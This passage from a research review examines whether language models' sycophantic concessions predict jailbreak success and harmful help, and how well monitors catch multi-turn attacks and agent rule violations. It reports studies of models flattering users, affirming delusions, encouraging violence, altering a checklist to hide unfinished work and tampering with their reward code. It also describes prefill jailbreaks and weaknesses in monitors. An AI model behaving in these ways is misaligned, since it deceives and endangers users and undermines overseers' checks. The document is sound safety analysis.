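The jailbreak training also lowered the share of harmless requests the model answered, from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set of requests that look like jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues used separate training data for the two problems and didn't report whether fixing one helped with the other.

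*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the sycophancy score relative to the original model, so 1.00 means no change and a lower score means less sycophancy.

| Training data | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% |
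| Repeated rejection by the user | 0.94 | 87% |

Training against sycophancy almost eliminated it but left jailbreaks nearly as successful as before.

Jailbreak data reduced sycophancy, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because the same data didn't reduce jailbreaks in that model. The researchers also used different methods for the two kinds of training. The sycophancy training matched the model's internal activations, while the jailbreak training matched its written replies, so the difference in results may not come from the data.

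In the last row, the training examples taught the model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers, and jailbreaks then succeeded 87% of the time. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which helps with a frustrated user but not when it should refuse. Training a model to respond patiently to someone who insists on 42 could have the same side effect unless the examples also include refusals.

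They also wrote the opening words of a compliant answer and had the model continue. This raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points in the original model and by 34 points after sycophancy training. The increase also shrank after the other two kinds of training, to 34 and 40 points, so reduced sycophancy may not be the reason. The supplied words began an answer to the harmful request itself, so they push the model toward compliance much more strongly than an earlier concession about a sum.

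### From sycophancy to wider misbehaviour

Some researchers worry that small failures such as flattery could grow into much worse ones if training keeps rewarding them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat on. The model began by echoing users' political views and later learned to alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its reward, an act they call *reward tampering*.

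The model tampered in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did in 100,000. Retraining it to behave well on the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. These results don't isolate the effect of sycophancy, because the later tasks rewarded cheating much closer to tampering.

A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked instead at models that learned to cheat on programming tasks, and found that wider misalignment followed. Betley and colleagues had already reported a similar effect, now called *emergent misalignment*, from ordinary fine-tuning. After they trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, the models began giving hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions.

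Training on bad advice, which is closer to training on false statements, can have the same effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a judge model rated more than 95% of the answers from OLMo 3 7B as aligned before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, the model gave many more misaligned answers. The version trained on career advice generally did worst on questions about safety and harm, but it also gave misaligned answers about everyday relationships and its own views.

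Extra pretraining text about well-behaved AI doesn't seem to prevent harmful fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining, one of which had seen such text. All four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports.

There is some evidence that the narrow and the broad failures depend on the same parts of a model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed selected weights from Qwen2.5-14B. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice then produced substantially less misalignment than it did in the intact model. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and unrelated to the training topic, so the measure excludes bad advice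 that the model repeated.

These experiments mostly use open-ended questions rather than testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. The training also differs from a concession because in training the user asks for advice and gets a wrong answer for no apparent reason, whereas a user who insists on 42 gives the model an obvious reason to say it.

Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. They suggested that the request explains the insecure code without implying bad intentions. The $20 explained the students' lie in much the same way. A user's pushback also explains a false answer, so training a model on concessions might do less damage than training it on unprompted falsehoods.

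But a harmless explanation can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational examples and found notable misalignment only when the prompt resembled those examples. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3–0.4% of answers. A model trained on concessions could similarly seem safe until a user pressures it. The two larger Qwen models behaved roughly this way after sycophantic training.

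An experimenter could check this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same false answers. The first copy's examples would show the assistant giving the false answer only after the user insisted, and the second's would show it doing so without any pushback. If pushback works like the educational request, the first copy should refuse plain harmful requests about as often as before but give in more often under pressure, while the second should refuse less often with or without pressure.

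## Whether models that concede more also refuse less

Another way to look for a common cause is to compare models as their developers released them. If a single tendency to please causes both behaviours, the models that concede most should also refuse least.

### The Gemini audit

In *The Granularity Gap*, Patrick Keough collected 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models to 350 prompts. The prompts included bids for praise, questions based on a false assumption, and requests for help with something unethical. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the eight models, scored the responses from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, untruthfulness and failure to refuse. Sycophancy correlated with untruthfulness at 0.40 and with failure to refuse at 0.36.

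The judge gave all three scores in a single call, which could create such correlations by itself. A judge that marks a reply down for gushing may also mark it down on scales that have nothing to do with gushing. Keough acknowledges that the data can't separate this effect from a real link.

The correlation also depends heavily on who scores the responses. On a sample of 1,200 responses, three other judge models produced correlations between sycophancy and failure to refuse of 0.23, 0.26 and 0.41. Five people, including Keough and three of Keough's relatives, rated 73 responses, and their scores produced a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the Gemini judge's scores on the same responses. A fairer test would take the sycophancy score from one judge and the refusal score from another, which Keough's published data would allow.

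Many prompts also contained nothing harmful to refuse. In five of the seven categories, the judges noted this in 20% to 52% of their votes. When a user demands to be called a genius and the model complies, the reply can count as both sycophantic and a failure to refuse, so the two scores will tend to rise together.

The requests for unethical help are more informative because they suggest that a model can help with something harmful without flattering the user. Without extra instructions, the models' responses to these requests had the lowest average sycophancy score of any category, yet the models went along with 15.1% of the requests, the second-highest rate.

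Keough also combined responses produced under different instructions. In about a third of cases, the model received a short instruction to correct false premises. This instruction lowered average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16 and the rate of failing to refuse or correct the user from 12.3% to 0.1%. Because the instruction lowered both, mixing these responses with the others would produce a correlation even if the two behaviours were unrelated under each instruction.

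### Responses and models

A correlation across responses doesn't show that the models that concede more also refuse less. Suppose two models misbehave only when a prompt is pushy. On pushy prompts, the first flatters the user 40% of the time and helps with something harmful 10% of the time, while the second does each 20% of the time. Flattery and harmful compliance are correlated across all their responses, because neither happens on mild prompts, even though the model that flatters more helps with harmful requests less often.

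Keough's results by generation show how this can happen in practice. The table combines all three sets of instructions:

| Gemini generation | Average sycophancy (1–5) | Let a false assumption pass | Went along with an unethical proposal | Gave in to claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.43 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| 2.5 | 1.83 | 1.6% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| 3.0 | 1.48 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

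Gemini 2.5 was the most sycophantic generation and went along with the most unethical proposals, as you would expect if models had a general tendency to please. But it let the fewest false assumptions pass, though those differences could be due to chance. Much of its extra sycophancy was flattery. Without extra instructions, Gemini 2.0 models resisted 72.0% of demands for praise, and Gemini 2.5 models resisted 43.1%. Gemini 3 returned almost to the original level of sycophancy, but gave in to claimed authority three times as often as Gemini 2.0.

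Three generations from one company are too few to establish a pattern. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how readily 15 models yielded to a single user who claimed authority and to a group of other AI agents. The correlation between the two across models was about 0.56, so either one explained less than a third of the variation in the other. If two such similar behaviours are only moderately related, the link between concessions and refusals could easily be weaker.

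### Models tested on both behaviours

Two benchmarks score models on both agreeing with delusional users and giving them harmful help. For *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 conversations in which a user's delusion grows over 12 messages, and each conversation ends in a request that could lead to harm. They ran the conversations with eight models and had GPT-4o mini score how far each reply confirmed the delusion and how far it enabled the harm.

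The two scores had a correlation of 0.77. The models' rankings on the two scores had a correlation of about 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average on both scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest.

But the harmful request grew out of the delusion. In half the conversations, the user only hinted at a plan, and the final request could look innocent by itself. A model that did not detect the delusion had little basis for refusing. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the correlation. By contrast, recognising why getting into a neighbour's email account might be harmful doesn't depend on adding 17 and 26 correctly. The judge also read the whole conversation before scoring harm, so the model's earlier agreement may have affected the score.

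Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, avoided some of these problems by replaying real conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. At each point, the tested model saw the original transcript, including the original chatbot's replies, and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 judged each behaviour separately, and the researchers chose conversations for each behaviour. The scores for endorsing delusions and for helping with violence therefore come largely from different conversations. The table shows how often some of the models did each:

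| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Facilitated violence | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 19.4% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 14.9% | 20.6% |

Across all 18 models and reasoning settings, the rank correlation between endorsing delusions and facilitating violence is about 0.91. It is still about 0.82 without the GPT-5.4 family, which did well on both. This is the best evidence that models which affirm more false beliefs also give more harmful help.

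Opus 4.7 is one exception. It endorsed delusions less often than the large Qwen model but facilitated violence more than five times as often. The pattern also doesn't hold for discouraging violence. Without the GPT-5.4 family, the rank correlation between endorsing delusions and discouraging violence is only about 0.16, and Grok 4.20 discouraged violence more often than Opus 4.7 did. So a model that rarely endorses delusions may still fail to discourage a user who talks about violence.

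The conversations about violence came from only four people, so one person's chats could strongly affect the ranking. Developers also differ in how much they train their models on mental health crises. Extensive training on such conversations would probably reduce both delusional agreement and harmful help, even if the model had no general tendency to please. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give the same models false sums and harmful requests unrelated to mental health.

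OpenAI and Anthropic made a broader comparison in 2025 by testing each other's models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found some sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) also describes o3 as the most robust model, but lists o4-mini among those more willing to help with misuse. o3 did well on both measures, which fits a shared tendency. However, sycophancy also appeared in models that raised less concern about misuse, so its presence alone didn't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

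Results for the strongest models also depend on the kind of pressure. GPT-5 rarely followed a false expert in the test by Çelebi and colleagues, but the later GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 usually chose unsafe actions in *History Anchors* when told to stay consistent with a harmful history. These are different models, and the later ones may have been following the instruction. Still, a low rate of concessions to users does not guarantee that a model family will behave safely under other kinds of pressure.

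### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI unintentionally provided a rough before-and-after comparison when it updated GPT-4o in 2025. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

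OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused this by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. One of the changes was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

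Since the update was released after these checks, it probably didn't cause a large increase in compliance with openly malicious requests. That would fit the training experiments in which models became much more sycophantic but refused plain harmful requests about as often as before. But OpenAI gives no refusal rates for the two versions, so a smaller change could have gone unreported.

Press reports suggest that the model gave harmful encouragement to users who wanted support. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes users' reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, which it attributes to Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating going hungry when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

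In that case, the affirmation was itself the harmful help, so no earlier concession is needed to explain it. Individual cases also don't show how often the model did this or whether the previous version would have refused. Rerunning the same conversations on both versions would have shown whether the previous one refused.

### Affirmed delusions in real chats

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The conversations were mostly with GPT-4o. Many involved beliefs that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had made a great scientific discovery.

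The researchers drew up 28 labels, such as "endorses delusion" and "facilitates violence". A Gemini model read each message with the three before it and scored how well each label fitted. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters at a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.61 for the raters' agreement with one another. The researchers checked by hand every user message the model had labelled suicidal or violent, and kept 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones.

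More than 70% of the chatbots' messages in these logs were sycophantic, by the lower of two figures in the paper. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a related analysis, found that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A chatbot may have gone along with a belief from the start without ever giving the right answer, so these chatbot messages aren't necessarily concessions.

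After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged or facilitated violence, 33.3% and 17%.

Moore and colleagues looked at how chatbots responded to users' suicidal or violent messages, but they did not test whether chatbots were more likely to encourage harm after affirming a delusion, because they did not compare cases by what the chatbot had said earlier. Finding an affirmation before each harmful reply would be weak evidence of a link. If 70% of a chatbot's messages are sycophantic and they occur at random, the chance that at least one of any three messages is sycophantic is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, so nearly every safe reply would also follow an affirmation.

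A better test would compare the chatbot's responses to violent messages from the same user, to see whether they were worse when it had recently endorsed the delusion than when it had challenged it. With only 82 violent messages, there may be too few challenges for this comparison.

The content of the delusion may matter more than the fact that the chatbot agreed. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and talked of killing people who worked there. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first, but encouraged revenge if he still wanted it. Someone who accepts that the company killed a conscious being has a reason to think revenge is justified.

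Affirmation might also lead to harm by changing the user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* fitted statistical models of how delusional messages follow one another, and a model in which chatbots and users influence each other fitted much better than one in which chatbots don't influence users. The better fit doesn't prove causation, since something else in the conversation could have encouraged both sides. Still, a user who wins an argument about a sum might become bolder and push harder for help with the email account, and an experiment with a fixed final request would miss this effect.

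Replaying the logs gives some evidence about how earlier messages affect the model itself. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 another 350 messages of history in *DelusionEval*, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis, each extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. GPT-5.4 showed no clear change in how often it facilitated harm, but it did so so rarely that a small effect would be hard to detect.

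The added messages contained both the user's delusions and the chatbot's affirmations, so the affirmations alone may not have caused the increase. A closer test would keep the user's messages and replace the chatbot's affirmations with polite disagreement.

The 19 people had all reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The logs therefore can't show how often affirming a false belief leads to harmful encouragement in ordinary use, or whether it makes such encouragement more likely.

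*DelusionEval* shows how much selection can matter. It used excerpts from logs where the original chatbots had behaved badly. In these excerpts, 11.7% of the original replies facilitated harm, compared with 6.7% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. Most of the original replies probably came from GPT-4o too, so much of the drop may come from selecting a model's worst replies and then generating new ones. Missing system instructions or memories of earlier chats could also have contributed.

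## Whether a concession can serve as an early warning

Even if conceding a falsehood never makes a model more compliant, a concession could still be a warning sign. A developer could test a model before release by measuring how often it concedes. Or it could flag concessions in real conversations and check the replies that follow more closely.

The test before release relies on a link between models' concessions and their refusals, such as the strong correlation on one benchmark between endorsing delusions and facilitating violence. But a developer can check whether a model refuses harmful requests by sending it some. Counting concessions helps mainly when harmful compliance is too rare to measure. Suppose harmful compliance triples from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 3 in 10,000. A test with 1,000 conversations will probably contain no harmful replies either way. If concessions also tripled,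 from 2% to 6%, the same test would show about 60 concessions instead of 20.

Concessions can serve as an early warning only if the rates of conceding falsehoods and complying with harmful requests rise and fall together. In the fine-tuning experiments, large changes in sycophancy often left refusals of plain harmful requests almost unchanged. So a rise in concessions is a good reason to test a model's refusals more thoroughly, but a fall isn't evidence that refusals have improved.

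An alarm has a harder job, because it has to pick out individual conversations.

### How often an alarm would be right

Four quantities describe how well an alarm based on concessions would work:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of conversations ending in harmful compliance in which a concession comes first.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of all other conversations that contain a concession.
- *Predictive value* is the share of alarms that are right.
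- *Lead time* is how long before the harmful reply the alarm goes off.

Nobody appears to have measured these for concessions, so here is an invented example. Suppose 1% of 100,000 conversations end in harmful compliance. A concession precedes 30% of those and occurs in 5% of the rest:

| | Concession | No concession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in harmful compliance | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Doesn't | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

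The alarm goes off 5,250 times and is right 300 times, or 5.7% of the time, which is nearly six times the base rate of 1%. It misses 700 of the 1,000 conversations that end in harmful compliance. The absence of a concession lowers the chance of harmful compliance only from 1% to 0.74%.

In general, with base rate p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f,

predictive value = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)].

The alarm is right much more often in a high-risk group, such as users the developer has already caught attempting misuse. If 20% of their conversations end in harmful compliance and the other rates stay the same, 60% of alarms are correct.

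But the other rates probably wouldn't stay the same. High-risk users may also be more persistent, and persistent users get more concessions whether or not they go on to obtain anything harmful. If concessions occurred in 25% of this group's conversations that produce nothing harmful, instead of 5%, the alarm would be correct only 23% of the time, barely above the group's base rate of 20%.

Whether a predictive value of 5.7% is good enough depends on what the developer does after an alarm. Ending the conversation would cut off about 94 innocent users for every 6 real cases. Having a second model check the next few replies would take little compute, and the user wouldn't notice.

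The alarm also has to detect whether the user's claim is false. Otherwise it would go off when a model accepts a valid correction, or changes its answer after the user only asks whether it is sure, as Jittham's models did.

### Lead time

*Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a study of fraudulent phone calls, shows why detection and early warning need separate measurements. Among 27 calls that ended in financial exploitation, a simple statistical method raised the alarm by the harmful turn in 96%, but at least one turn before it in only 33%. In a chat, an alarm during the harmful turn could still block the reply, but so could a filter that reads the reply.

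An alarm could go off slightly before the model concedes. *SPINE* (2026) uses the term "soft cave" for a reply in which the model has weakened its position and dropped its correction but hasn't yet endorsed the false claim. In the invented exchange, this might be a reply that stops mentioning 43 and tells the user that sums can be confusing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, predicted sycophancy from a model's internal states early in its response. But both signals warn of the concession itself, and the developer wants to be warned about how the model will behave afterward.

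### Detectors that follow the conversation

A concession alarm would have to perform as well as existing detectors. Ozmen and Majumdar represented the content of each message as a list of numbers, so that a conversation became a path, and tried to predict from the path's shape whether an attack would succeed. The AUROC was initially 0.99, but almost all of this came from conversation length, because failed attacks ran longer than successful ones.

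The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 with only the first six turns of conversations at least that long. It was 0.67 without the sixth turn and 0.61 with only the first two. Llama Guard 4, a standard filter for harmful content, did no better than chance without the last two turns.

A yes-or-no signal has an AUROC of (1 + sensitivity − false-alarm rate) / 2, so the hypothetical concession alarm would score about 0.63. That score isn't strictly comparable with Ozmen and Majumdar's, because they compared successful attacks with failed ones, all of a single type, and included no ordinary conversations. They suggest that one of the useful features of the path's shape reflects the target model gradually conceding, but they didn't check whether it conceded anything.

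Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, built a detector meant to go off before the model complies. They define its *lead* as the turn of the first harmful reply minus the turn of the first alarm. If the alarm goes off at turn 3 and the harmful reply comes at turn 5, the lead is 2. A negative lead means the alarm came after the harmful reply.

Their detector computes a risk score for each turn from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and keeps a running total. If e is the amount by which a turn's score exceeds the normal level, the new total is

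max(0, previous total + e).

If the values of e are 1, 2, −0.5 and 3, the running totals are 1, 3, 2.5 and 5.5, so with a threshold of 5 the alarm goes off on the fourth turn. When the total gets close to the threshold, the detector also simulates three more turns of an attack and three more of a harmless conversation. If the predicted risks differ enough, it raises the alarm early.

The detector's average lead was 1.06 to 1.20 turns on three sets of attacks, compared with −0.89 to 0.55 turns for eight other methods. On the largest set, it caught 88.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations.

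The lead depends heavily on the definition of a harmful reply. Yan and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if at least two of three classifiers labeled it harmful. When one classifier was enough, the lead on the largest set fell from 1.11 turns to −1.53, so the alarm usually came after the first reply that any classifier labeled harmful. The attacks were also artificial, GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and all the results come from one small model.

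Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up risk in a similar way against a different kind of attack. The monitor caught 12.1% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 15.1% of clean conversations. Its alarms were right 36.9% of the time. This is higher than 5.7%, but worse than flagging conversations at random, because 42% of the conversations contained a successful attack.

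The mix of conversations also affects the results in *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested a detector from the security company Highflame on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. The paper reports an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and predictive value, of 0.84. If both were 84%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless conversations. With the same error rates, its predictive value would fall to about 17% if only 1% of conversations were attacks.

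### Detectors for agents

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) monitored agents that read files, ran code and sent emails in a simulated workplace. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It then looks up how often agents in that state, on that type of task, later broke a safety rule.

On 72 test runs, 38 of which contained a violation, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. Its false-alarm rate was 11.8%, but only 34 runs had no violation, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%.

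Most of this performance may come from knowing the type of task. Across all 357 runs, agents broke a rule in 100% of communication tasks and 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3–4% of debugging and system administration tasks. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without looking at what the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%), almost exactly the monitor's rates. Watching the agent may still help predict when a violation will happen. An alarm based on concessions would also need to be compared with a simple baseline, because it might only be detecting which users are persistent.

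Other monitors use agents' activations. The monitor in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds up how far an agent's activations move along a direction associated with harm. On one benchmark, where every turn advanced the attack, it caught every attack in all six models, with an average false-alarm rate of 12%. On another, where only about a quarter of the inputs were harmful, it caught 60–85%, with no false alarms.

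The second benchmark is more like a chat that contains a single concession. The monitor caught only 7–40% of the attacks in it before Wang and colleagues corrected for the changes in activations that harmless activity also causes. A system that counted every small sign of agreeableness could have the same problem, because the signs would add up in any long, friendly conversation.

Detecting an attack doesn't necessarily stop it. When the monitor flagged a suspicious step, it added a reminder telling the agent not to carry it out. On the first benchmark, the monitor caught every attack, but 25% still succeeded, down from 84%.

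Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied something closer to a concession, in which an agent refuses repeatedly and then gives in. In six workplace scenarios, another agent pressed it for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret that its operator had told it never to share. Before each reply or action by Qwen3-32B, a simple classifier read the model's activations. The results below come from scenarios that Raghav left out when training the classifier:

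| What the classifier had to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The agent leaks the secret in this reply or action | 0.96 |
| It leaks the secret in the next one | 0.75 |
| It leaks the secret in this round or the next | 0.67 |
| It leaks the secret at some point | 0.53 |

The activations could be used to predict the leak just before it happened, but they were almost no help in predicting whether the agent would eventually give in. Predicting the leak didn't really require activations, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.96 on separate test conversations, compared with 0.98 for the activations.

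With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless replies and actions, the classifier caught 31 of 38 leaks, and 24% of its alarms were correct. But it raised at least one false alarm in 59% of the conversations in which the agent kept refusing. These conversations typically contained 23 replies or actions. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%. A concession alarm would also have many chances to go off by mistake in a long conversation.

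The next table shows the predictive value of some of these detectors, assuming that 1% of cases are bad. The false-alarm rate for conversation shape follows from the other figures that Ozmen and Majumdar report.

| Signal | Bad cases caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession (invented rates) | 30% | 5% | 5.7% |
| Conversation shape (Ozmen and Majumdar) | 68% | 40% | 1.7% |
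| Running total of risk (Yan and colleagues) | 89% | 7.9% | 10% |
| Agent's data and tools (Dhodapkar and Pishori) | 94.7% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Shift in activations, first benchmark (Wang and colleagues) | 100% | 12% | 7.8% |

These rows are only roughly comparable because the studies define bad cases differently. Some datasets count every attempted jailbreak, while others count only the successful ones (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, 2026).

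Still, each of the alarms would be correct at best little more than a tenth of the time. When only 1% of cases are bad, most of any detector's alarms will be false if its false-alarm rate is above about 1%, so low predictive value isn't specific to concessions. If the invented rates are realistic, the bigger problem with concessions is that they would miss most of the bad conversations.

### What a concession would have to add

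A developer who already runs one of these detectors needs to know whether concessions add any information. Suppose the detector built by Yan and colleagues runs on the same 100,000 conversations. It would flag about 887 of the 1,000 bad ones and about 7,820 of the other 99,000. Suppose the developer then reviews only the flagged conversations that contain a concession.

If concessions appear in 30% of the bad flagged conversations and 5% of the others, as in the first example, a developer who reviews only the flagged conversations with a concession reads about 657. About 266 of them are bad, so the predictive value rises from 10% to 40%. But the detector's false alarms may come mostly from persistent users, who also win concessions often. If 30% of the false alarms contain a concession too, the predictive value stays at 10%, and the developer misses most of the bad conversations that the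 detector flagged.

A test of a concession alarm should compare conversations that an existing detector scores equally and check whether harmful compliance is more common in those with a concession. Raghav's results are a reason for caution, because requiring a text monitor or classifier to agree with the activation classifier before stopping an agent didn't help. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking conversations, compared with 10 for the activation classifier alone. Raghav suggests that a second check needs different information from the first.

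A concession might provide some early warning, because it can come many turns before the harmful request, when the activation signal that Raghav measured was close to chance. But nobody has shown that concessions predict harm any better than activations do that far ahead.

The test would also need harmless conversations that look suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes some in which the user discusses cybersecurity over several turns, as an attacker might, but never asks for anything malicious. The equivalent for concessions would be a user who insists that 17 and 26 make 42 and then asks for help getting back into their own email account.

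### Acknowledging a problem without acting on it

A concession alarm relies on what the model says, which can be a poor predictor of what it does next. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* with models that answer questions using documents from a search. They planted misleading documents in six scenarios about health, finance, technical safety and the environment. In each conversation, the user asked the model to reconcile the conflicting evidence in the third turn and to make a recommendation in the fourth.

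Models that acknowledged conflicting evidence were no more likely to give a safe recommendation. People labelled 450 pairs of responses, and in each of four small models, the rate of dangerous recommendations after an acknowledgement was within about 2 percentage points of the rate without one. In a typical failure, the model noted the conflicting evidence but still recommended the dangerous option.

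Encouraging a model to admit uncertainty had mixed effects. In Qwen2.5-32B, it raised the rate of acknowledgement from 43% to 92% but reduced dangerous recommendations only from 94% to 87%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same instruction reduced dangerous recommendations from 15% to 8%.

The percentages for the two models aren't comparable, because people judged the smaller model's recommendations and another language model judged the larger one's. The automated judges often mistook a safe discussion of risk for a dangerous recommendation. For Qwen2.5-7B without the instruction, they put the rate at 67% instead of 15%. The scenarios were also synthetic, and 450 pairs spread over several models and instructions may be too few to detect a moderate link. But the main finding also appears in the human labels, so it doesn't depend on the automated judges.

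If acknowledging a problem doesn't predict a safe recommendation on the same subject one turn later, then sticking to 43 as the answer to the sum is even weaker evidence of how a model will handle a request to get into someone's email. A monitor that flags concessions would miss a model that said all the right things and then did something harmful. It could also flag a model that humoured the user about the sum without becoming any less careful. Monitoring what the model does, such as which files it opens or which messages it sends, avoids this problem, though only for models that act through tools.

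### Planting a false claim on purpose

An alarm triggered by concessions can't work in most users' conversations, because they never insist on anything plainly false. A developer could instead insert a false claim and see whether the model accepts it.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asks models about false details, such as the wrong width for an invented star, in documents of increasing length, and records whether they correct the detail, agree or do neither. It repeats 20 of the questions unchanged as the text grows, so harder questions can't explain a change in the results. The same method could show whether a model gives in more easily as a conversation gets longer.

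Testing a model with a false claim could affect the rest of the conversation. If conceding the claim makes the model more compliant, the test could cause the compliance it was meant to predict. If the pressure instead makes the model treat later requests as suspect, the test could make it less helpful to an innocent user.

A developer can avoid this by copying the conversation so far, adding the false claim to the copy, recording the reply and then deleting the copy. Because the model works only from the transcript, the user's own conversation continues unchanged.

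One claim wouldn't be enough, though. Suppose a model normally accepts 10% of false claims, and something in the conversation has raised this to 30%. Testing one claim would miss the change 70% of the time. The developer could instead test 20 copies of the conversation, each with a different claim, and raise the alarm if the model accepted at least five. This would catch the change 76% of the time and raise a false alarm 4% of the time when nothing had changed. Each check would require 20 extra replies.

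These figures assume that the 20 results are independent, which they wouldn't be if every copy disputed the same sum in different words. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks most questions in six different ways and handles this problem by treating the question, not the wording, as the independent unit in its statistics. The developer would also need copies with a neutral remark in place of the claim, because models abandon answers even without pressure, as *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* notes.

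Developers might also train their models to pass the test. Training against sycophancy nearly eliminated it in Gemma 3 27B but left jailbreaks almost as successful as before, so a model could reject nearly every false claim and still be almost as easy to jailbreak. New and varied claims would stop a model from memorising the answers, but they wouldn't help if it had learned to reject falsehoods in general without getting better at refusing harmful requests.

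For that reason, it makes sense to test refusals as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with a separate set of 35 harmful requests. A developer who is already testing copies of a conversation could put a harmful request into some of them, which would measure harmful compliance directly. False claims might still reveal a change that refusals miss, because a model could refuse all 35 requests both before and after a conversation has weakened its resistance, yet accept false claims more often afterward. Nobody has tested whether such a rise would predict later harmful compliance.

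Finally, models often comply with harmful requests without conceding a falsehood first. The median successful attack in *PsychJail* worked on its first turn, so an alarm triggered by a concession in an earlier turn could catch at most half of the successes. The developer would still need a filter that checks the first request and reply.
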